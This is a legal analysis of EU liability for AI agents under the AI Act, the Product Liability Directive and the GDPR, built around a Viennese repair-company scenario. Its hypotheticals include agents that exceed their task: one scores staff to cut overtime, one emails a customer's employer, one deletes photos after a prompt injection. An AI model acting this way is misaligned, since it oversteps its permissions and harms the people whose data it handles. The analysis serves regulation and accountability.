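The provider of an agent that is not high-risk has few duties under the Act beyond the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some other uses. Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

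If the repair company used a separate agent only to advise customers, Article 50 would entitle the woman with the leaking boiler to know she was writing to a machine, but it would not require the advice to be safe.

The bans in Article 5 apply to every AI system. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office considers two of them "particularly relevant" to agents: the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The manipulation ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a sales agent could break it even if nobody told it to deceive customers. But the harm must be significant, so the ban doesn't cover most bad bargains.

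### How another firm becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the article's current wording, lists three cases in which responsibility for a high-risk agent passes from its original provider to someone else.

| What the new firm does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk agent | A repair company resells the Viennese booking agent under its own brand |
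| Substantially modifies a high-risk agent | A retailer adds video analysis to an agent that screens CVs |
| Gives an agent that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose | A company turns an office assistant into a recruitment tool |

In each case the new firm becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a check, before sale, that the system meets the high-risk requirements). Article 25 allows a contract to allocate these duties differently only where the firm has rebranded the agent.

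A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any of the model's code. Schnurr gives the example of a company that rents a general-purpose system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with carefully written instructions, and receives a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider because it changed the system's purpose.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), says this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

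Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. In March, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models. The final text names AI models among the components. It exempts many free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models.

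Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have prohibited high-risk uses, but Schnurr considers it unclear whether such a supplier still has to help if a customer builds its product into a high-risk system anyway. The preamble does not resolve this. Under the passage reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely "unless provided otherwise", and the disagreement is about whether Article 25 provides otherwise. A customer that has ignored a prohibition has all the duties of a provider but may have no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

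The original provider may not know about the change. Schnurr finds no clear duty on the new firm to tell the original provider, and a company that rents out a model or agent online to thousands of customers can hardly monitor what each of them does with it.

### Exclude high-risk uses or design for them

According to Nannini and colleagues, a firm that sells a platform on which customers build or run their own agents cannot know in advance what customers will use it for. The firm can either exclude employment, credit, healthcare and other high-risk uses, by contract and by technical means, or design the platform to meet the strictest requirements it can foresee. If it does neither, a customer's high-risk use may make the firm the provider of a high-risk system, or at least require it to give assistance as a supplier.

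Designing an agent for high-risk uses is expensive because it requires data governance, human oversight and a conformity assessment, even though most customers may only want the product for invoices and meeting notes. Excluding those uses is also expensive because it means turning away banks, hospitals and personnel departments, which are some of the most valuable customers. Sellers therefore have an obvious incentive to exclude high-risk uses only in the contract and not enforce the exclusion, because this costs much less than either option.

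Under the Commission's draft, a clause in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the seller's examples or marketing promote. If a firm's terms forbid recruitment but its website shows the agent ranking applicants, the firm is selling a high-risk system. The seller's limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials.

The case is harder when a seller is consistent about the exclusion but its agent will rank CVs for anyone who asks. Under the draft's wording, the exclusion probably still works. The draft mentions feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses only in connection with sellers that have failed to set consistent limits. If the limits are consistent, ranking CVs is misuse, and a customer who does it becomes the provider. The Act itself does not mention technical restrictions in this context, but Nannini and colleagues advise sellers to add them,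 and Schnurr wants guidance on how strong they would have to be.

Nannini and colleagues also argue that the original provider must still assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. But that duty comes from Article 9, which applies only to high-risk systems. If excluding high-risk uses keeps a provider's system out of that category, Article 9 does not require the provider to consider what will happen when customers ignore the exclusion.

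The Omnibus amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban's test goes beyond intended purpose. A provider also breaks the ban if its system's design or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and there are no reasonable safeguards to prevent them. A disclaimer would be little help to a seller under that test. Lawmakers could have written something similar for recruitment or credit scoring in the same amendment but did not. A seller could argue from this that consistent paperwork is enough for Annex III.

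Responsibility for the same use can therefore depend on the wording of the seller's website. If the seller's exclusion of high-risk uses fails, the seller was the provider of a high-risk system from the start and its customer is only a deployer. If the exclusion works, the customer is the provider and the seller may have no obligations. No court has yet ruled on the question.

### When nobody chose the high-risk use

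Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff still choose candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of skills and degrees. It is unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose. If a few summaries are enough to change it, thousands of ordinary companies will become providers under the Act without noticing. But a much higher threshold would deny applicants the Act's protection whenever a company screens them informally.

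Agents make this harder because they choose their own intermediate steps. If the Viennese repair company tells a general-purpose agent to hire a receptionist, and the agent collects applications, ranks them and sends out rejections, a court could reasonably treat recruitment as the purpose the company gave it. But if the company only tells the agent to reduce overtime, the agent might start scoring the office staff and giving fewer shifts to the slower ones. It would then be evaluating workers, which is a high-risk use, even though nobody at the company had decided to use it that way.

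Schnurr concludes that Article 25 does not fit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. He wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, in a project with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Some of his advice would suit those companies, such as keeping routine updates outside the rules, but this problem follows from the wording of Article 25. A year earlier, CERRE (2025) had similarly found that agents do not fit neatly into the Act's categories of high-risk system and general-purpose model, and that much of the risk depends on how firms deploy them.

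### The deployer's duties

Once an agent is high-risk, Article 26 requires its deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people with the authority to oversee it. The deployer must monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. An employer must tell its workers before using such an agent at work. The deployer must also tell people when the agent makes or helps make a decision about them in one of the listed areas.

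These duties are lighter than the provider's, and they depend on good instructions. The software house can tell the repair company how to check job offers to engineers, but it cannot write useful instructions for every task someone might give a general-purpose agent.

Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The Viennese repair company would therefore not have to do one. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 27 leaves out private employers. They also think a periodic assessment is unsuitable for an agent that changes how it makes decisions as it is used.

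If the agent is not high-risk, the deployer has hardly any duties beyond disclosure. It must take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus clarified that the deployer does not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Agents that change after sale

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product safety law, under which anyone who rebuilds a machine must have it checked again. For a high-risk AI system, it means a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The retailer in Schnurr's example clearly makes such a change when it adds video analysis to its CV screener. Retraining the screener on the past year's applications is a less clear case, even if it slightly shifts the results between demographic groups.

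An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone deciding to modify it. The agent may remember earlier tasks and adjust to the responses it gets, or a tool it relies on may change. Lawyers and engineers call this behavioural drift. A rule that compares a system before and after a modification is hard to apply to drift, because there may be no particular day when the modification happened.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that goes on learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original assessment. This gives providers a reason to describe the expected changes as broadly as they can, because if the description covers almost any behaviour, hardly any change will count as substantial. With a narrow description, an agent that learns from its work may need repeated reassessment.

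Drift can also spread between systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of an operation, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to set the alarm levels on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, within the limits it declared in advance. The estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, but the other two systems now receive estimates their makers never tested them on. The ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them, and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

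Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. Once the requirements apply, the provider would have no right to sell such an agent, so strictly speaking there is no gap in the law. But the authorities would have to find out that the agent had drifted, which would be difficult. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though he warns about the extra work for firms. Such a check would not help with a general-purpose agent that has never had a conformity assessment, because there is no original result to compare it with.

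The high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. Replacing an agent's underlying model would probably count as a design change, but drift in its behaviour might not. If it doesn't, an agent that went on sale in November 2027 could behave quite differently two years later and still be exempt.

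### No right to damages

A person who thinks a firm has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority but cannot claim compensation under the Act. If a deployer has relied on a listed high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could learn a good deal from this explanation but would have to sue for compensation under another law. A breach of the AI Act may help to prove that case.

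### Enforcement or new rules

Virkkunen's view that the present laws are enough is strongest for developers, whose duties already apply and do not depend on what customers do. The Commission's draft, if adopted, would also support her view on agents, because sellers could no longer advertise an agent for every use without accepting any responsibility. For now, though, that support comes from a non-binding draft about duties that do not yet apply. Article 25 has also been postponed.

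Article 25 moves responsibility between firms, so Gardhouse and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say the Act assumes clearly separate roles. But the Act does assume that some firm made an identifiable choice, such as rebranding the agent or giving it a new purpose. Their criticism is therefore right when an agent changes its own behaviour or takes on a high-risk task that nobody gave it.

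The Commission could answer part of this in its guidelines on Article 25 by stating who is responsible for the agent that started scoring staff to save overtime, and what technical barriers a seller needs to rely on an exclusion. After December 2027, the best test would be a case against a seller whose documents consistently forbid using the agent for recruitment, although many of its customers do so. If the authorities could hold the seller responsible, Virkkunen would have a good argument that the Act needs only enforcement. If they could pursue only the customers, one by one, lawmakers would have reason to extend the test they wrote for sexual images to Annex III.

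## When product liability pays for harm done by an agent

The AI Act gives no right to compensation to the woman who burned her hand relighting the boiler. Her best hope is the revised Product Liability Directive, if the agent is new enough to fall under it and Austria has put it into national law. Liability under the directive is strict, so she would not have to prove fault, but she would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her a kind of damage the directive covers.

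### Software as a product

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product, and how the customer gets it makes no difference. The preamble, printed in full in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), includes software on a device, in the cloud or rented out as a service. Under the preamble, the provider of an AI system under the AI Act should also count as a manufacturer. The software house in Vienna therefore supplies a product even though it rents out its agent by the month.

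Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial. If a hobbyist's open-source calendar tool fails inside the booking agent, the company that built the tool into its product is liable, but the hobbyist is not.

Services are exempt too, and agents often do work that people used to provide as a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a study by law professors, tentatively suggests asking who mainly uses the software. On this test, a firm that gives customers a tool supplies a product, while a firm that runs the software itself to deliver something else supplies a service. A companion chatbot is clearly a product. The repair company's agent is harder to place, because customers type into it but the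 company runs it to serve them. That doubt doesn't help the software house, because it supplied the agent to the repair company as software, and the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, whether or not they bought it.

Lawmakers have already classified AI as a product, and a manufacturer is unlikely to persuade a court that its agent is too variable to be one. Petruta Pirvan argues in an opinion piece for the IAPP that AI behaves more like a service, since its results depend on who sets it up, with what data and in what surroundings. She is right that much of the harm will come from careless use, which the directive leaves to national law.

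### Wrong advice and wrong actions

A manufacturer has a better argument against liability when the agent's only fault was giving wrong information. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, lost twice and appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

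In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. The Court regarded the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. The advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper, so it was not one of the newspaper's characteristics. The injured reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

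*KRONE* interpreted the old directive, but the preamble to the new one keeps the principle that information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Bertuzzi (2024) expected model developers to use this argument. The AI company behind the Viennese agent could argue that the boiler instructions were information, just like the horseradish recipe.

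In reply, the customer could point out that a newspaper prints words somebody else wrote, while the agent composes its answer by running.

The European Parliament and Council say in the preamble that software can cause damage "through its execution", which fits an agent that works out a dangerous answer. Their examples of digital services that can make a product defective include live traffic data in a navigation system, and traffic data is surely information. Bertuzzi adds that *KRONE* was a much simpler case about a finished product, whereas a model is usually a component.

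The customer's argument seems stronger, although no court has ruled on it. It would be weaker if the agent had copied a passage word for word from a manual that the repair company had loaded. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a law journal commentary on *KRONE*, accepts the result but not all of the Court's reasoning, so the ruling may not extend far beyond newspapers.

The information argument hardly matters once an agent acts. If the agent itself restarts the boiler over the internet, or deletes a customer's photographs while tidying her account, the software has done the damage directly, without anyone reading and following advice.

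Causation is also easier to prove in such cases. The European Law Institute warns that causation can be difficult to prove when the output only prompted a person to make a harmful decision. National law largely governs this issue. The customer in Vienna lit the flame herself. If she ignored a strong smell of gas, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

### Which harm the directive covers

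Article 6 contains a closed list of damage. Applied to agents, it gives these results:

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A customer follows the agent's advice and burns her hand | Yes, including medical costs and lost earnings |
| A user develops a depression that doctors recognise as an illness | Yes |
| A user is anxious or upset, but not ill | No |
| The agent ruins a van that its owner uses for work and holidays | Yes |
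| The agent ruins a van that its owner uses only for work | No |
| The agent deletes family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| The agent deletes files that their owner uses partly for work | No |
| The agent sends a customer's door code to a stranger | Not by itself |
| The agent offers less work to people with foreign-sounding names | Not by itself |
| The agent sells a client's shares at a loss | No |

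Only individuals, not companies, can claim for their own damage, though an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of monitoring software that goes wrong and floods a building. A tenant could claim for ruined furniture, but a company that owned the building could not claim under the directive for repairs to it.

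The rules are stricter about data than about other property. A self-employed heating engineer can claim for a laptop he uses both at home and at work, but not for a customer list stored on it. Lawmakers excluded all data with any professional use because they feared too many lawsuits.

National law may not cap the total, but it decides whether the victim also gets money for pain and suffering.

Product liability covers lost money only if the loss results from injury to a person or damage to property or data. A customer with a burn can recover a month's wages if the injury keeps her from working, but an engineer who loses a month's income because the agent wrongly suspended his account cannot, because his is a pure economic loss.

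The directive does not cover a client's financial loss from an agent's bad investment advice. Such a loss is not among the types of damage in Article 6, and the preamble expressly excludes pure economic loss. The European Law Institute uses flawed investment software as its example of a loss the directive does not cover. Nannini and colleagues overlook this limit in one of their examples, in which a software fault feeds stale data to a financial advice agent, the agent recommends a sale, and the client loses a significant sum. They conclude that strict liability applies under the directive. The agent may well be faulty, but the client would have to rely on other law, usually the contract.

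### Who has to pay

The software house is the agent's manufacturer and is liable for defects in any part of it, including the AI company's model. The customer can also sue the AI company if the model was itself defective and made the agent defective. The two companies are then jointly and severally liable, and neither can exclude its liability to her by contract.

The model counts as a component even though it runs on the AI company's own computers, because a component can be intangible and can be a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The AI company is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the software house's instructions. It might show, for example, that the model normally tells people to leave a faulty boiler alone, but the software house had instructed it to solve every problem without calling an engineer.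 A claimant will usually find it easier to sue the maker of the agent than the AI company.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable as well, and so is any authorised representative in the EU, meaning someone the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out certain tasks for it. If there is neither, the victim can claim against a firm that stores and dispatches the product, but this is little help with software that customers use online. A distributor is liable only if the victim asks it to name a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. A customer whose agent came directly from an American website may therefore have nobody in Europe to sue.

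Agents also use tools that other people add later. The software house is responsible for a tool if it supplied the tool, authorised it or presented it as part of the agent, but not merely because it made the connection possible, recommended a brand or did not forbid the tool. A court deciding whether the agent itself was defective must still consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. For example, an agent that behaves dangerously whenever someone connects an ordinary calendar could be defective even if the calendar comes from another firm.

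Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If product safety law has its own test for a substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

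Suppose the repair company connects the booking agent to customers' boilers so that the agent can restart them remotely. If the software house never authorised this, the repair company has probably become a manufacturer. It can avoid liability if it proves that the defect lay in a part of the agent that its change did not affect. The software house remains responsible if it sells the connection as an optional extra.

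This test differs from the one in Article 25 of the AI Act. A company that uses an office assistant to rank job applicants may be the provider under the AI Act but only a user under the directive.

### When the deployer escapes

A company that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive, even if its own mistake contributed to the injury, as when the repair company loaded an old manual. If the agent was also defective, the software house must pay the customer in full, because a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. But if the agent was safe and the old manual alone caused the injury, the customer has no claim under the directive and must prove that the repair company was at fault.

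A deployer that builds its own agent has no such protection, since the directive treats a firm as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Veedfald* (2001), where a hospital made a defective liquid and another hospital under the same Danish authority used it to treat a patient. The European Law Institute thinks the ruling could extend to a company that develops software, or has it developed, and uses it to provide a service. The institute is less sure about cases where the software and the service are too closely interwoven for a court to assess separately.

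The repair company might also be liable through its app. An app is a product, and the Institute suggests that a service people reach through an app could count as a component of that app. Dangerous advice from the agent could then make the app defective, and the repair company would be liable if it had commissioned the app. The Institute admits that a court may find this argument too far-fetched.

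Branding is another risk, because a company that presents a product as its own counts as the manufacturer. If the chat window shows only the repair company's name, customers may well assume the company made the agent. The company could argue that it was offering them repairs rather than software.

Outside the directive, a deployer can still be liable under national law. The law firm SKW Schwarz points out that users of AI can be liable under German contract and tort law, and that a blanket exclusion of liability in their standard terms has no effect. In February 2024, a court in Kiel held an information service liable for inaccurate information it had generated with the help of AI.

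### Proving the defect and its effect

Courts judge whether a product is defective by what the public at large may expect, not by what the injured person hoped for. They consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" will not prevent liability for an otherwise unsafe agent because, under the preamble, liability cannot be avoided by listing every conceivable side effect.

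It is hard to say how safe an agent should be. When one bottle in a million explodes, that bottle is defective, however good the others are. But every customer of the software house uses the same agent, which may give dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A court could treat that one piece of advice as proof of a defect or ask whether the agent as a whole is safe enough. The directive does not settle which approach applies, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, predicts problems of interpretation when claimants try to prove a defect in a system that adapts.

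Once the customer has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide with an EU chapter by Freshfields lawyers, lists design documents, source code, training data and test reports as possible examples. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may attend a hearing, and can require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

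The defendant may even have to create new documents by compiling or sorting the evidence it has. It is unclear whether this duty covers new tests, such as running the same conversation a thousand times to see how often the agent gives the dangerous answer. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the customer has sued the software house but the repair company holds the only complete logs, she will have to rely on national law to get them.

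Article 10 then allows the court to presume some of what she has to prove:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal or foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
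| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut every one of these presumptions.

The last row matters most for agents. The Product Liability Directive mentions machine learning in its preamble as a source of complexity, and states there that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. But she must still show that a defect was likely. In the boiler case, the saved conversation would help her considerably to do so. A claimant whose agent failed silently in the background would have much less evidence.

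Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) describes the practical effect as a reversal of the burden of proof. Defendants will resist that reading because lawmakers wrote in the preamble that they wanted to avoid a reversal. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who co-wrote the European Law Institute's study, told Bertuzzi that the provision was a "loose cannon" because nobody could predict how national courts would use it.

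### A breach of the AI Act as evidence

Under the second presumption in the table, a breach of the AI Act could help an injured person get compensation. If an agent breaks a mandatory safety rule in the Act, the court would presume the agent is defective, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. Nannini and colleagues describe a breach of Article 15, which covers accuracy, as strong evidence of a defect.

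Only some duties in the Act are product safety rules. Freshfields distinguishes requirements for the product, such as accuracy, cybersecurity and the quality of training data, from duties about the company's procedures, such as risk management and technical documentation. It doubts that breaching a procedural duty makes a product defective, since a company can keep poor records and still sell a safe agent. Later in the same article, it less convincingly gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption.

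Freshfields also classes human oversight as a procedural requirement, which is debatable. The Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that a person can intervene, and a missing stop button is a flaw in the product. Logging is a clearer case, because the directive's preamble expressly applies the presumption to products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation.

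The rule must also protect against the kind of damage the victim suffered. The Viennese agent may be high-risk because it allocates work to engineers. If the software house broke a rule on biased training data, that breach would do little to help the claim of a customer with a burned hand.

The bigger obstacle for now is that the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest, and a provider cannot breach a duty that does not yet bind it. Both Freshfields texts and the paper by Nannini and colleagues appeared before the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties, so the presumption they describe in relation to accuracy and data quality is not yet available to claimants. Claimants may never be able to use it against an agent that is already on the market when the duties begin and whose design does not change significantly afterwards.

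Some of the Act's rules already apply, including those for model developers. Bertuzzi suggests that a court could presume a defect if a developer withholds information about a model's relevant limits from integrators. A claimant with a psychological illness might invoke the ban on harmful manipulation, though no court has yet decided whether the ban is a product safety requirement.

While the AI Act's requirements are postponed, a claimant can still argue that the public expects a recruitment or medical agent to be accurate. But she has to persuade the court without a presumption that the agent was defective, and the manufacturer will reply that lawmakers chose to delay the requirements.

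An ordinary office agent may have no safety rule to break even after 2028, because the high-risk duties will not apply to it. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's general product safety regulation probably does not cover stand-alone software either. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, covers much stand-alone software but deals only with cybersecurity, and it may not apply to an agent that a firm offers purely as an online service. Claimants injured by such agents will mostly have to show an obvious malfunction or excessive difficulty in proving their case.

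Complying with the AI Act does not in itself protect a manufacturer from liability. Compliance is a defence only if obeying a legal requirement made the product defective.

### Learning, missing updates and attacks

The directive treats drift in an agent's behaviour more simply than the AI Act does. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if no one can identify when the agent changed.

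A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The software house can update its rented agent whenever it likes, so it can rarely use the defence.

The development risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered, is also weaker for a rented agent. Courts judge whether a defect was discoverable by the most advanced knowledge available, including knowledge that emerged while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. The software house may be unable to predict a particular wrong answer, but everyone in the industry knows that models sometimes give confident, false answers, and a court could well decide that this tendency is the defect.

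The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer can be liable if the agent became unsafe because the manufacturer did not supply a necessary one. It cannot then defend itself by showing that the defect arose after it placed the agent on the market. If the software house supplied a safety update but the repair company, running the agent on its own computers, did not install it, the software house may escape liability. The repair company is not liable under the directive either, because it only uses the agent, so the injured customer would need a fault-based claim. This gap seldom arises with rented agents, because the supplier installs the updates itself.

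Attacks by outsiders do not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the agent was defective. Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent delete a customer's photographs. The customer does not have to find the attacker, but she must show that the agent's vulnerability to the attack made it less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

The outcome of such a case may depend on the agent's permissions. Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. An agent that only summarises emails should have no technical means of sending or deleting them. If the software house gave the agent a power it did not need, the customer has a strong argument that the design was defective. The customer's case is harder if the agent's job required that power, because every existing defence against prompt injection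 makes an agent less reliable, less useful or slower.

### Agents already on the market

Agents that went on the market before 9 December 2026 remain under the old rules unless they are substantially modified. Many will still be in use years later, after hundreds of updates, most of which will not bring them under the new rules. Under the preamble, a product that changes substantially through an update, or because an AI system keeps learning, counts as newly supplied when it changes.

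If the repair company's agent dates from October 2026 and gets a calendar fix in March 2027, a customer would still have to sue under the old law. If the March update instead lets the agent guide customers through restarting a boiler, the software house has probably created a new product with a new hazard. Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify. It might greatly change the agent's performance, but it would not count as substantial under the directive's test if the manufacturer had foreseen it in its initial risk assessment. Manufacturers therefore have the same incentive as under the AI Act to predict changes broadly.

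Nannini and colleagues see a deep problem in product safety law, because it is unclear whether an agent that changes while in use has been supplied again. The preamble answers that question for liability, but the date of a gradual change may still be hard to prove. A customer injured in 2028 might need records of how the agent behaved two years earlier, and the software house may be the only firm that has them.

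A victim must sue within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and the responsible firm. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but routine updates do not.

The meaning of "placed on the market" is also uncertain for an online agent. EU product law usually applies to each item separately, so a toaster sold in 2027 is a new product even if the model dates from 2020. An online agent has no individual copies. If a customer subscribes in 2027 to a service launched in 2025, she could argue that the supplier provided her with a new product, and the supplier could argue that the product had been on the market for two years.

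## Who answers under the GDPR when an agent misuses personal data

The customer whose door code the Viennese agent sent to a stranger cannot claim under product liability law, because the disclosure injured nobody and damaged nothing. She may be able to get compensation under the GDPR, which already applies to any agent that handles information about identifiable people, regardless of the agent's purpose or when it went on the market. The first firm she can turn to is usually the repair company, which is not liable under product liability law because it only used the agent.

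### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. Courts look at who actually makes these decisions, so a firm can be a controller even if its contract calls it a processor.

Under 2021 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, processors can choose technical details such as the software, but the controller has to decide which data to use, whose data to use, how long to use them and who may see them. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means counts as a controller for that use of the data.

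The Court of Justice interprets joint control broadly. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The Court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, since it had made this possible and gained publicity from it. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

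The Vienna repair company decides to use customers' names, addresses and door codes to arrange repairs, so it is the controller. The software house is its processor. The AI company is a sub-processor, and the software house needs the repair company's authorisation to engage it.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Suppose a customer does not answer the door, and the agent searches the web for her, finds out where she works and emails her employer about the leaking boiler. Nobody at the three firms chose this. The agent selected the data and the recipient, and the EDPB reserves those decisions for the controller. But software cannot be a controller, because it is not a person in law.

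The most detailed official guidance is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published in February 2026 by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD). The AEPD regards an agent as a means that an organisation chooses for a task, like any other computer system, and the agent's degree of autonomy as the controller's design decision. The agent might only make proposals, or it might act while a person watches. On this view, the repair company is responsible for the email to the employer because it let the agent search the web and send messages, even if it never imagined this particular message.

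The AEPD also denies that unpredictable behaviour is inherent in agents, and attributes it to poor control over the sources, tools and memory that a particular system uses. A company will therefore find it hard to defend itself by arguing that its agent behaved unpredictably.

The Dutch authority likewise holds that an organisation remains accountable for the agents it deploys. On 12 February 2026 it warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. In an answer to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, the Dutch government, however, lists as a risk that people will no longer know who is responsible for what an assistant does. Britain's regulator, the ICO, no longer applies EU law, but like the Dutch authority it holds in *Data protection and privacy risks*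 that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal data, even if it wants to blame the agent for an error.

The Spanish approach is convincing when the deployer can configure the agent. It is less convincing if the software house has built in a web search on every customer without telling the deployer. The EDPB accepts that a company can buy a standard service and still be the controller, provided it knows what the service does and agrees to it. A repair company that cannot find out what its agent looks up can hardly have agreed to those searches, and a court might well treat the software house as a controller for them.

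For the outside services an agent uses, the AEPD suggests asking what their role would be if a person did the same job without an agent, and then adding any extra use of data that the agent brings. Its examples lead to these results:

| What the agent does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Looks up opening hours without revealing who is asking | None |
| Sends personal data to an online language model to work out a reply | Processor |
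| Fetches an employee's bill from a car hire company | Separate controller |
| Sends a patient's treatment costs from a clinic to the insurer | Separate controller |

The controller must map these data flows and record each party's role. This is manageable if the agent is allowed to use only services on an approved list, as the AEPD recommends, but close to impossible if the agent finds new tools while it works. An agent might also accept a website's terms or consent to further uses of data on someone's behalf, and so bring in a controller the company doesn't know about. The AEPD says companies should not let agents give consent without some form of control.

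The deployer is the sole controller if it runs the agent entirely on its own computers, or if every supplier follows its instructions and uses the data for nothing else. When the agent runs in-house, victims have no claim against its maker under the GDPR, because a company that only sells the software and never handles the customers' data is neither a controller nor a processor. The GDPR's preamble encourages software makers to design for data protection but does not oblige them to. If a design flaw causes the agent to leak data, the deployer has to answer to the customers and then try to recover the money under its contract with the maker.

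### Suppliers that reuse the data

A developer or integrator becomes a controller once it uses the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a model. If the software house keeps the Viennese customers' conversations to improve the agent it sells to other companies, it is a controller for that use and remains a processor for the bookings. It needs its own legal ground for the reuse, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the customers' interests. The AEPD accepts that some reuse may be lawful, but it expects the original controller to check the supplier's terms before sharing any data.

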